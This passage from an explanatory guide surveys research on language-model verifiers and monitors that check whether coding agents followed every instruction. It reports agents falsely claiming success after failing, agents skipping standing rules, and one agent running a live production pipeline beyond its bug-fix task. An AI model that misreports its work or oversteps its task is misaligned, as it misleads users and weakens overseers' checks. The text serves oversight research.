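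Scoping makes each call shorter and cheaper, but it requires knowing which passage belongs to which requirement. In LIFT, the outline supplies this information. In the billing example, code could pick out the edits to the invoices endpoint for requirement 1, while requirement 7 applies only to the closing message. Other requirements have no fixed place. An agent could explain a removed test in a code comment, a commit message or its final reply, so the checker needs most of the record for requirement 5.

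### When there is no passage to show

Scoping should help less with omissions, although the LIFT study did not test this. Scoping selects the part of the work that the verifier needs to judge, such as a poorly written changelog entry. If the agent never wrote the entry, there is nothing to select, and confirming that it is missing still requires searching all of the work, which scoping was supposed to make unnecessary.

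If code selects the passage by filename or heading, an empty result is useful evidence, and the user may not need a model. A model that selects the passage by meaning may instead return the closest match it can find. For requirement 6, that could be a commit message that describes the new pagination. A verifier that sees only the commit message might accept it as the changelog entry.

Narrow scoping can also cause false alarms. For example, an agent may write its entry in a file called HISTORY when the code looks only for CHANGELOG.

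It is therefore safer to check that the required item exists before judging its content. Similarly, LIFT uses code to check that the headings match the outline and that each section has at least one paragraph, and uses the language model only to judge what the sections contain. If the item isn't in the expected place, the verifier should search the whole record before reporting an omission.

### The same verdict for different reasons

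People often read a verifier's reasons to decide whether to trust its verdict. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested whether those reasons stay the same when the verifier runs again. Four models wrote a total of 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented employee data. Each model then judged every text 90 times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness.

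The verdicts hardly changed. Average agreement between runs was above 99% in both tasks, for objective requirements such as valid JSON and for subjective ones such as a constructive tone. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or claim each was based on, grouped those that matched, and measured the share of runs in the largest group.

| Requirement | Runs giving the most common reason |
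| --- | --- |
| Performance review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement sounds action-oriented | 35% |
| Performance review has a constructive tone | 71% |
| Career statement has a punchy slogan as its headline | 83% |
| Performance review includes at least two project examples | 96% |
| Performance review repeats a given strength word for word | 98% |

A model asked to count words might report 185 in one run and 192 in another. Both are under a 200-word limit, so the verdict stays the same, but the count is unreliable and a 205-word text could pass. Code avoids this problem, and Shergadwala recommends using it for any check it can settle.

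The low figures for style are less worrying, because a model can cite one energetic verb in the first run and a different one in the second. The measure counts these as different reasons, even though both may be good evidence.

The reasons were most stable when a model could point to specific words in the text. This supports asking a verifier for a quotation, which code can then search for in the agent's record. For an omission, the verifier can only list where it searched, and that list could easily differ from run to run.

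The study measured stability, not accuracy. Verdicts varied more in MCJudgeBench, perhaps largely because its repeated runs used a temperature of 1.0.

Shergadwala also left out conditional instructions, because a verifier that sees only the finished text can't tell whether the condition arose. For example, if an explanation is missing, the writer may have forgotten it or may have had nothing to explain. A verifier with an agent's full record can usually check whether the condition arose.

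### Finer scores

A verifier that must answer yes or no can't express that it was almost undecided. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, recover some of that information from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer before it writes one. Their score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + ... + p(G) × G

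Here G is the highest score on the scale and p(g) is the probability of score g. Suppose a model rates two pieces of work from 1 to 5. It gives the first a probability of 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 4, and the second 0.6 for a 5 and 0.4 for a 4. An ordinary judge would most likely write 5 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

Kwok and colleagues used this to choose between two attempts at the same task by a coding agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, and weighted scores never tied. They also tried three ways to improve the weighted scores and measured how often the verifier ranked a successful attempt above a failed one.

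| Change | Correct rankings before | Correct rankings after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 runs averaged instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three criteria combined instead of one | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the agent met all the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the record contained no signs of errors. Each change added only a few points in a test of 200 sampled trajectories, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

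Breaking ties also creates wrong answers. In one example, two agents had each sped up a slow database query, but only one had checked its result against the original query on the real database. Over 100 runs, an ordinary five-point judge rated the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With weighted scores on the same scale, the judge rated the correct attempt higher 69 times and the wrong one higher 31 times. With 20 levels, those counts were 77 and 23. Weighted scores did better than flipping a coin for each tie, which would have given about 56 correct choices. But the ordinary judge never rated the wrong attempt higher, and its ties showed that it couldn't separate the two.

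This method ranks whole attempts and gives no verdict on individual requirements, so a user can't learn from it that the changelog entry is missing. A checklist could use the verifier's probabilities to decide what a person should check first. If a verifier passes requirement 6 with a probability of 0.55 and requirement 1 with 0.99, a person with time to check only one should check requirement 6. Kwok and colleagues did not test this use, and it would miss any omission that the verifier passes with a high probability.

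Reading the probabilities takes little extra computation, but some model providers don't make them available. Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround for those models. Their main results used eight repeats and three criteria, or 24 evaluations per comparison. Even so, their method is fast compared with rebuilding an agent's results to inspect them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replays the commands in an agent's record and checks the resulting files, which takes tens of minutes per record. The same paper reports that Kwok and colleagues' method takes about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds.

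### Verifiers trained for the task

Training can make a small model about as accurate as a much larger one. For *IF-CRITIC*, Wen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. They collected 110,000 instruction-response pairs and had DeepSeek-R1 judge each pair five times against a checklist and explain each verdict.

Much of the work was removing bad examples. Two other models rejected judgments whose explanation was wrong or didn't match the verdict. Scripts counted words and characters wherever a requirement set a length, and DeepSeek-R1 corrected its judgments to match the counts. Wen and colleagues then took a majority vote on each requirement and discarded requirements where fewer than 75% of the judgments agreed. In a manual check of 353 requirements, 96% of the remaining verdicts were correct.

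The model first learned to imitate these judgments. It then trained on pairs of judgments that differed only where one had a wrong verdict, so that it learned from the mistake and not from incidental differences in wording. When Wen and colleagues left out one filter at a time, accuracy fell most without the counting scripts, which fits Shergadwala's finding that models count words badly.

The trained model and Gemini-3-Pro seem about equal. Across the four collections, the trained model had an average F1 of 0.866, and Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.857 in its better format. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family as the trained model and five times its size but without the same training, reached 0.668. On unmet requirements alone, the trained model did best on two collections, and Gemini-3-Pro did better than it on the other two. One of the trained model's wins was on checklists written by a generator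 that Wen and colleagues had trained alongside it, which may have helped.

A trained verifier can also handle a whole checklist in one call without losing accuracy. Wen and colleagues trained a second version on single requirements, and it scored 2 to 4 points lower on every collection. The time saved matters most to people who run millions of checks. When Wen's team used verifiers to choose training examples for other models, QwQ-32B took about 13 times as long as IF-CRITIC.

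IF-CRITIC learned from another model's verdicts, so it may have learned any errors the filters missed. *AdvancedIF* describes a verifier trained on the written judgments of human experts, who checked responses against checklists. In a second stage, the verifier judged a wider range of cases and received a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. This training takes many hours of expert labor, and the verifier still depends on how careful those experts were.

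Both verifiers learned from responses to prompts and conversations, so they may not do as well on an agent's record of tool calls and edits. Few users could train their own. According to *LIFT*, closing the rest of the gap to human judgment would probably take a trained verifier, which would need far more than the paper's 305 labels. A few hundred labels can still help a user choose the pass mark. The LIFT verifier scores each requirement from 1 to 5 and passes anything that gets at least 4, a mark the researchers set by hand. The labels would show how many more unmet requirements a pass mark of 5 would catch, and how many more false alarms it would raise.

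## How reliable is a verifier on the long record of an agent's work?

The best verifier tested against human labels on coding agents' records was about as accurate as trained people when it judged one requirement at a time. Weaker models did much worse, and some fell to about chance when they judged four or five requirements in one call.

The billing agent's record had only nine steps, but a real coding record can run to 180 turns. The evidence about a single requirement may be spread over tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Suppose the agent sets the default page size to 50 in step 6, a test fails, and twenty steps later the agent changes the default to 100 as part of a repair. A verifier that quotes step 6 would mark requirement 2 as met, although the finished code violates it. A program that checks quotations would accept this one because the line is in the record.

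Some instructions also govern how the agent works, and the result doesn't show whether it followed them. The billing code looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests before editing it, so a verifier needs the order of the steps to judge requirement 4.

The record also includes the agent's own account of its work. The agent may have written early on that it would update the changelog once the tests passed, and its closing message says that everything is done. A verifier could mistake either statement for evidence that requirement 6 was met, even though the agent never edited the file.

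### How well agents keep to standing rules

Ding and colleagues' benchmark, OctoBench, concentrates on rules that apply throughout a task. It has 217 tasks in 34 coding environments and 7,098 yes-or-no checks, and the tasks are run on three agent platforms (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). About 79% of the checks concern formats, styles and policies, and only 12.5% test whether the agent wrote the required code.

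Agents passed most of the checks but rarely all of them in one task. Compliance generally fell as the number of turns grew, except for Claude Opus 4.5. It also varied by platform, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passing every check in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code and 4.4% in Kilo. In a separate set of tasks where the user's message deliberately conflicted with the project file, agents followed the message in 67% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

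When four models were told which checks they had failed, their rates of full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, but only to between 35% and 46%. The work therefore still needs another check after a user passes a verifier's findings back to the agent.

Three judge models produced these scores. Ding and colleagues consider the judges reliable because all three ranked the agents in nearly the same order and none favored itself. But judges that overlook the same kinds of failure can still agree on a ranking, so this is weak evidence that individual verdicts are right.

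The rate of full compliance is especially sensitive to false alarms. Suppose an agent meets all 33 requirements of a task, and the verifier wrongly fails 5% of met requirements. If its errors are independent, it will pass the whole task with probability

0.95^33 = 0.18

Some of the agents' apparent failures may therefore be the judges' mistakes. Failures that the judges miss lower the measured failure rate, so without human labels it is hard to say whether the true rate is higher or lower than the measured one.

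### Verdicts compared with human labels

Peng, Qi and colleagues supplied such labels in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with a piece of an agent's work, one requirement and a human verdict. For 843 of them, the researchers ran agents on OctoBench tasks and used its checks. These trajectories average 49,400 tokens. The other 1,615 cases use research reports that average 7,100 tokens.

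Two groups of people labeled every case independently, which took about 500 hours. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the rest. The labeling rules suit a search for skipped instructions because a plan to do something did not count as doing it, and a requirement without sufficient evidence counted as unmet.

The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the 18 models. The first two columns each average four categories of requirement, and the last four show the coding categories. "Task" covers the requested behavior and code changes, "rules" covers system and project rules, "tools" covers the correct use of tools, and "planning" covers progress and to-do lists.

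| Verifier | Research reports | Coding | Task | Rules | Tools | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 87.8 |
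| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 | 84.9 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 64.7 | 83.3 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The human score for coding averages the hired annotators' 94.8 and the researchers' internal group's 86.2, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but worse than the hired annotators. The comparison also slightly favors people because the final labels began as their verdicts, so if both groups made the same mistake, it was counted as correct.

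GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% gives only a lower bound on the share of unmet requirements it caught. Its accuracy on met requirements can't exceed 100%, so its detection rate for unmet ones must average at least 2 × 89.4 − 100 = 78.8% across the four categories. If it erred equally often on met and unmet requirements, it would get three or four verdicts wrong on a checklist of 33.

Even the lower bound is well above the roughly 60% that the best verifier caught in single responses. This is surprising because a long record ought to be harder to check, but the tests differ in several ways that favor RuVerBench. Its verifiers are newer, most ran at high reasoning settings, and each call contained one requirement. The researchers also removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, along with requirements that combined several conditions. An ordinary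 user's instructions would include some of both kinds.

In RuVerBench, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower on coding than on research reports. The difference was 2 points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Qwen3.5-27B. The length of the records probably explains part of this, but the two tasks also have different kinds of requirements.

The coding scores also depend on few failures, since people judged only 145 of the 843 requirements unmet. If those failures were spread evenly, the tools category would contain about 16, and one changed verdict on an unmet requirement would move a model's score there by about 3 points. The 18-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tools is hard to dismiss, but a gap of a point or two between overall scores may not reflect a real difference.

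### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues examined the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. A verifier may accept partial evidence as proof that the agent met the whole requirement, or it may fail the agent for not doing something that wasn't required.

One rule told the agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs with several inputs. The agent combined some tests but left others repetitive, and GPT-5.4 marked the rule as followed based on the combined ones. In another case, an agent broke a rule by editing a file without reading it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked that rule as followed because the agent had just created the file and, by the model's reasoning, already had its contents. That is a reasonable excuse, but the rule made no exception for newly created files.

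In a third case, a hidden system prompt forbade the agent to reveal secret keys or to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule as its reason. The verifier was asked only whether the agent had kept the system prompt secret, and it answered yes because the agent had protected the key.

Peng and colleagues give an example of an invented requirement from research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a suitable software filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution. In coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements. GPT-5.4 might therefore fail the billing agent on requirement 5 for not explaining why it removed a test, even though it had removed none.

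Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive on coding records and sometimes overlooked missing steps. These tendencies did not carry over to research reports, where GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. The three models made mostly different mistakes, which matters when combining verifiers. Their sets of errors overlapped on average by 20.6% in coding and 16.1% in research reports.

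### Noticing an ignored instruction but excusing it

A verifier can also recognize a violation but treat it as unimportant. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as monitors. Each monitor reads an agent's full record and scores the severity of a given kind of failure from 1 to 10. The 2,904 records come from coding sessions to which a model had added failures, including leaked credentials, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions. Each monitor was told which kind of failure to look for, but not where it was or how severe.

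In one record, an agent that was asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data and cost money. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

Ignored instructions were the hardest kind of failure for most models to score. Opus 4.8's overall ranking was closest to the reference ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the reference scores came from other models that had been given information about the inserted failures. Apollo Research adjusted that scoring process until its staff agreed with 99 of 100 scores they reviewed, but the results still measure agreement with models more than with people.

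Severity scores are a poor way to find every skipped instruction. A missing changelog entry does little harm and deserves a low score, so a user who reviews only records that score 7 or more would miss it. It is better to ask the verifier first whether the agent met the requirement and then, separately, how much any failure matters.

### Strict prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tested three common ways to improve a verifier or make it cheaper, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. One was a strict prompt, which allowed the verifier to pass only explicit and complete compliance. On coding records, it raised the scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered those of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 and GLM-5.1 by 4.6. Another was a flexible prompt, which allowed equivalent wording and actions. It lowered the coding scores of five of the six models.

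Small changes here are probably noise. A fifth of the coding cases would contain about 29 unmet requirements, perhaps only three of them in the planning category, and changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by about 4 points. The larger changes suggest that a strict prompt can help a weak verifier and harm a stronger one, so a user should try the prompt on labeled examples first.

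Batching several requirements into one call lowered scores far more. The table shows how many points three of the models lost on coding records, compared with asking about one requirement per call.

| Requirements per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

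All six models lost accuracy when they checked four or five requirements per call. On research reports, checking two to four requirements per call changed the scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifier having to search a long coding record again for each requirement.

That is plausible, but it may not explain the whole loss. Subtracting the largest losses from the models' scores on the full benchmark leaves Kimi at about 53, DeepSeek at 50 and GLM at 45. Guessing would score 50. Peng and colleagues assigned a random verdict whenever their software couldn't read an answer. A batched answer has a more complicated format than a single one, so format errors may have made some verdicts random. A user could detect unreadable answers and ask again, and batching would then do less harm.

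Asking 33 questions in separate calls is expensive at this length, since it takes about 1.6 million input tokens. In Apollo Research's tests, scoring one record for one kind of failure cost about $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 with Opus 4.8. At those prices, 33 calls would cost about $1.30 with Gemini 3 Flash or $14 with Opus 4.8. Scoping each call to selected steps could shorten it, but the selection would have to include any later repair that undid an earlier one.

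Repeating the same question and taking a majority vote produced smaller but useful gains. Five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points on coding records and Kimi by 3.0, while Seed 2.0 Pro gained only 0.3. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes.

The mathematics explains why more votes stop helping. If a verifier has probability p of judging a requirement correctly in one run, and its runs are independent, a majority of three is correct with probability

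p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a verifier has a 0.8 probability of judging a requirement correctly, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.896, so voting helps. If that probability is 0.4, the majority is correct with probability only 0.352, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely. For 19.8% of the coding requirements, GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict. Its score hardly changed with three or five votes, and was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

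Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models worked better than rerunning one model. Its best combinations always combined models from different providers, but it chose and scored them on the same data, which inflates the measured gain. Errors were strongly correlated between some models from the same provider, by up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

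### False claims of completion

An agent's closing message can mislead a verifier even when the verifier has the rest of the record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 records of customer-service agents from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 records and claimed success in 616 of those failures (36%). The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result.

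Advani used 295 of these records to test whether five models could tell if the agent had completed its task. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a verifier rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, and prompting the verifiers to work through a short list of completion criteria did not help.

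The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the record without the closing message. With the message, it scored 0.576. Three of the other four models also improved when Advani removed the message, but none of them scored above 0.56, so the message's confident language can't be the only problem.

Advani also gave three of the models the full task specification and concluded that verifiers do not lack information but fail to use it. The results don't quite support this, because Sonnet scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.576 with the ordinary prompt, though neither matched its best result. Knowing the requirements seems to have helped that model, but not enough to make it reliable.

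A second test, on coding agents in the AppWorld benchmark, is weaker evidence than it appears. The best verifier scored 0.54 at distinguishing agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. But both groups had failed, so a verifier that perfectly judged whether the task was complete would mark both as incomplete and score 0.5.

On the customer-service records, a simple program that learned which words accompany false claims was much better than the models at catching false successes. When each method could flag 10% of the records, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best model caught 13%, hardly more than random flagging would. But half of the program's flags were wrong, and it needed labeled examples from the same kind of work. It also can't tell a user which instruction the agent skipped, so it is useful mainly for choosing records to inspect.

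The verifiers in this study, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are older than those in RuVerBench, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. *GAUGE* (2026), which studies when to distrust judge models, gives an example of how easily the error can arise. A customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a particular style. The agent made 12 of its 13 tool calls correctly and reported that both changes were complete, but it had never modified one of the orders. A judge model rated the customer's satisfaction at 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave 5.5. Both were rating how satisfying the conversation was, not whether every order had changed.

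It is safer to give the verifier facts that don't depend on the agent's account. In Smyth and colleagues' study of overclaiming, code recorded which files had reached the agent, and the judge compared that list with the agent's claim to have reviewed everything. For the billing agent, code could list each changed file and each test run with its step number. That list would omit the changelog and show that the only test run came after the edits.

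### Verifiers with tools

A verifier that only reads the record depends on what the agent happened to display, but one with tools can open the finished files, query the database or run the tests itself. Zhuge and colleagues introduced this approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), in which one agent evaluates another. Their method needed a list of requirements for each task, and they tested it on machine-learning tasks they built for the purpose.

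The successors have produced mixed results. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes its own checklist, searches the agent's log for evidence and uses tools where needed. It was correct on 61.9% of 42 general tasks, compared with 57.1% for a GPT-4o judge given only the final output, a difference of two tasks. It was correct on 73.7% of 38 programming tasks, compared with 63.2% for the GPT-4o judge, a difference of four tasks. The agent had completed 28 of the 38 programming tasks, so a program that always answered "completed" would also have scored 73.7%.

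The verifier's errors are more informative than its scores. Bhonsle and colleagues found that their system sometimes took a passage from the agent's plan as proof that the agent had carried out the action. In another case, it relied on the agent's log and passed a wrong answer because its design did not allow it to solve the task itself. So tools help only if the verifier uses them to get independent evidence.

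*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with and without tools. It used 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office programs. For the data systems and office tasks, it replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the files or database, which the verifier could then inspect. The table shows F1 scores for verdicts on whether the agent succeeded.

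| Kind of task | GPT-5 mini, record only | GPT-5 mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, record only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files and folders | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
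| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both averages by about 13 points, and the largest gains came on presentations, whose appearance is hard to reconstruct from a list of actions. The tools helped less with databases, perhaps because the agent's queries and their results were already in the record. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro did without them (75.1), but GPT-5 mini did not.

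Verdicts improved with more rounds of interaction on the four kinds of task where Shi and colleagues tested this. More reasoning did not reliably improve them. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with reasoning set to low, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with its thinking mode on.

When someone can write a fixed check for the final state, it may be more reliable than a model that reads the record. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, such checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge model matched it on 95. On single checklist items, agreement was much closer, at 97.3% for the checks and 92.2% for the judge, but a task usually involves several items, so small differences add up. The judge often saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest, whereas the checks could read the program's state directly.

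*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, the system that replays an agent's commands, also keeps the evidence behind each verdict so that a person can repeat the check. On 445 records from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its verdicts matched the official results more often than those of the strongest scoring method it was compared with. In one case, a program had passed the official tests despite breaking a condition stated in the task, and the system produced an input that exposed the fault. A user can run that input again, which gives much stronger evidence of the fault than a written explanation would.

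For the billing agent, the verifier could check requirement 6 by opening the changelog, and it could read the final code to find the page size that a later repair had changed. But it couldn't tell from the finished project whether the agent ran the tests before its first edit. The verifier could restore the old code and run the tests itself to learn whether they passed before the change, but that wouldn't mean the agent had followed the instruction. To check requirements about process, the verifier needs a complete record of the agent's steps in order.

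## Which mistakes do an agent and its verifier share?

An agent and its verifier are both language models, and sometimes they are the same model. If both make the same mistake about a requirement, the agent fails to meet it and the verifier marks it as met. Shared mistakes can arise in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Both models may misread an instruction the same way. The billing agent's project file says to run the tests before and after. The agent may think the tests only need to pass when the work is finished, and so run them just once. A verifier that reads the instruction the same way will find the test run in step 8 and mark requirement 4 as met. The verifier is applying the wrong standard, so more evidence won't correct its verdict, but a clearer checklist item might, such as "one test run before the first edit and another after the last".

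Both models may also overlook the same kind of instruction. The agent and the verifier could both easily miss the changelog update because it has little to do with pagination and the instruction is in a project file, not in the user's message. A checklist helps here because it has a line about the changelog.

Finally, the verifier may favor work that resembles its own. For example, if the agent's entire changelog entry were "Improved invoices", a verifier from the same model family might accept it but reject an equally vague entry in another model's style. The natural remedy is to use a verifier from a different family. This bias should matter more for half-done work than for omissions, because when the agent skips an instruction, the verifier has nothing to favor except the agent's claim to have finished.

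Overlooking the same items can greatly lower the detection rate. Suppose an agent has 20 prominent requirements and 10 obscure ones, and omits 2% of the prominent ones and 20% of the obscure ones. That makes 2.4 omissions per task on average. If the verifier catches 90% of the prominent omissions and 40% of the obscure ones, its detection rate is

(0.4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4) / 2.4 = 48%

The same verifier would catch 73% if the omissions were spread evenly over all 30 requirements.

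Nobody seems to have measured how often an agent and its verifier overlook the same instruction. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice questions or from preference tests, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. This evidence can show whether models tend to fail on the same items, but not how many skipped instructions a verifier will miss.

### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

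Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree by being right. On Helm, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

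Using an agent and a verifier from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors. According to the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If each were one standard deviation more accurate, that share would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared company or architecture added 7 or 8 points, and the same rise in accuracy added about 5.

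Kim and colleagues then took each company's most accurate model on Helm and used its answers as the answer key for the other models. Each of these judges inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for some models from the judge's own company. Stronger models scored lower than they should have, since the judge marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

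A verifier with a checklist doesn't have to solve the whole task, so it may avoid some of these errors. But it still has to interpret each instruction. If it misreads "before and after", it will check the agent's work against the wrong requirement.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Agreement on wrong answers ignores how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that includes confidence, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

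CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model assigns a probability to every option of a question. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to those probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has K options, then

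chance agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / (K − 1)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its CAPA (a measure of overlap in mistakes) with each judge. The correlation between CAPA and a judge's scores averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable and deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant,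 the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges and remained statistically significant for all nine.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

More accurate models also had higher CAPA scores when Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the study doesn't identify the cause. A stronger agent and verifier would each make fewer mistakes, but they might share a larger proportion of those that remain.

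CAPA is imperfect evidence of a hidden link between models because its chance formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two unrelated models will both choose it, and their CAPA will rise.

### Allowing for hard questions and tempting answers

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether models still fail together once difficulty and tempting options have been taken into account. They estimated the difficulty d of a question from the share of other models that failed it, then fitted each model's probability of failing at that difficulty. If models i and j fail independently, they should both fail with probability pi(d) × pj(d). The Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) measures how far the actual failures exceed this:

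BEI = average of (1 − d)^w × (F − pi(d) × pj(d))

F is 1 if both models fail the question and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − d)^w gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. The main results use w = 1. If two models each fail 10% of the questions at some difficulty, and their failures are independent, they should fail together on about 1% of them. If they fail together on 5%, the excess is 4 percentage points before weighting.

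A companion measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), uses only the questions both models get wrong. It measures how much more often they choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity with other models would predict.

Among 18 models from six families, Kuai and colleagues found significant dependence between models, both within and across families, including among recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They then used three of the models as judges on a separate set of questions. When a judge had a higher BEI or CIG with a model, a larger share of the answers it approved from that model tended to be wrong (rank correlations of 0.51 for BEI and 0.52 for CIG). A plain correlation of the models' errors barely predicted that share (0.06).

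This result may partly reflect the accuracy of the models being judged. A judge can seem more lenient with a weaker model when it isn't. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. About 5% of the answers it approves will be wrong if the model is right 80% of the time, and about 18% if the model is right half the time.

The choice of w matters too. When Kuai and colleagues used the same BEI values to predict judges' errors on a set of math problems, the correlation was 0.44 with w = 1. It was 0.28 or lower, and not significant, with the five other values of w they tried.

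### Does a model favor its own work?

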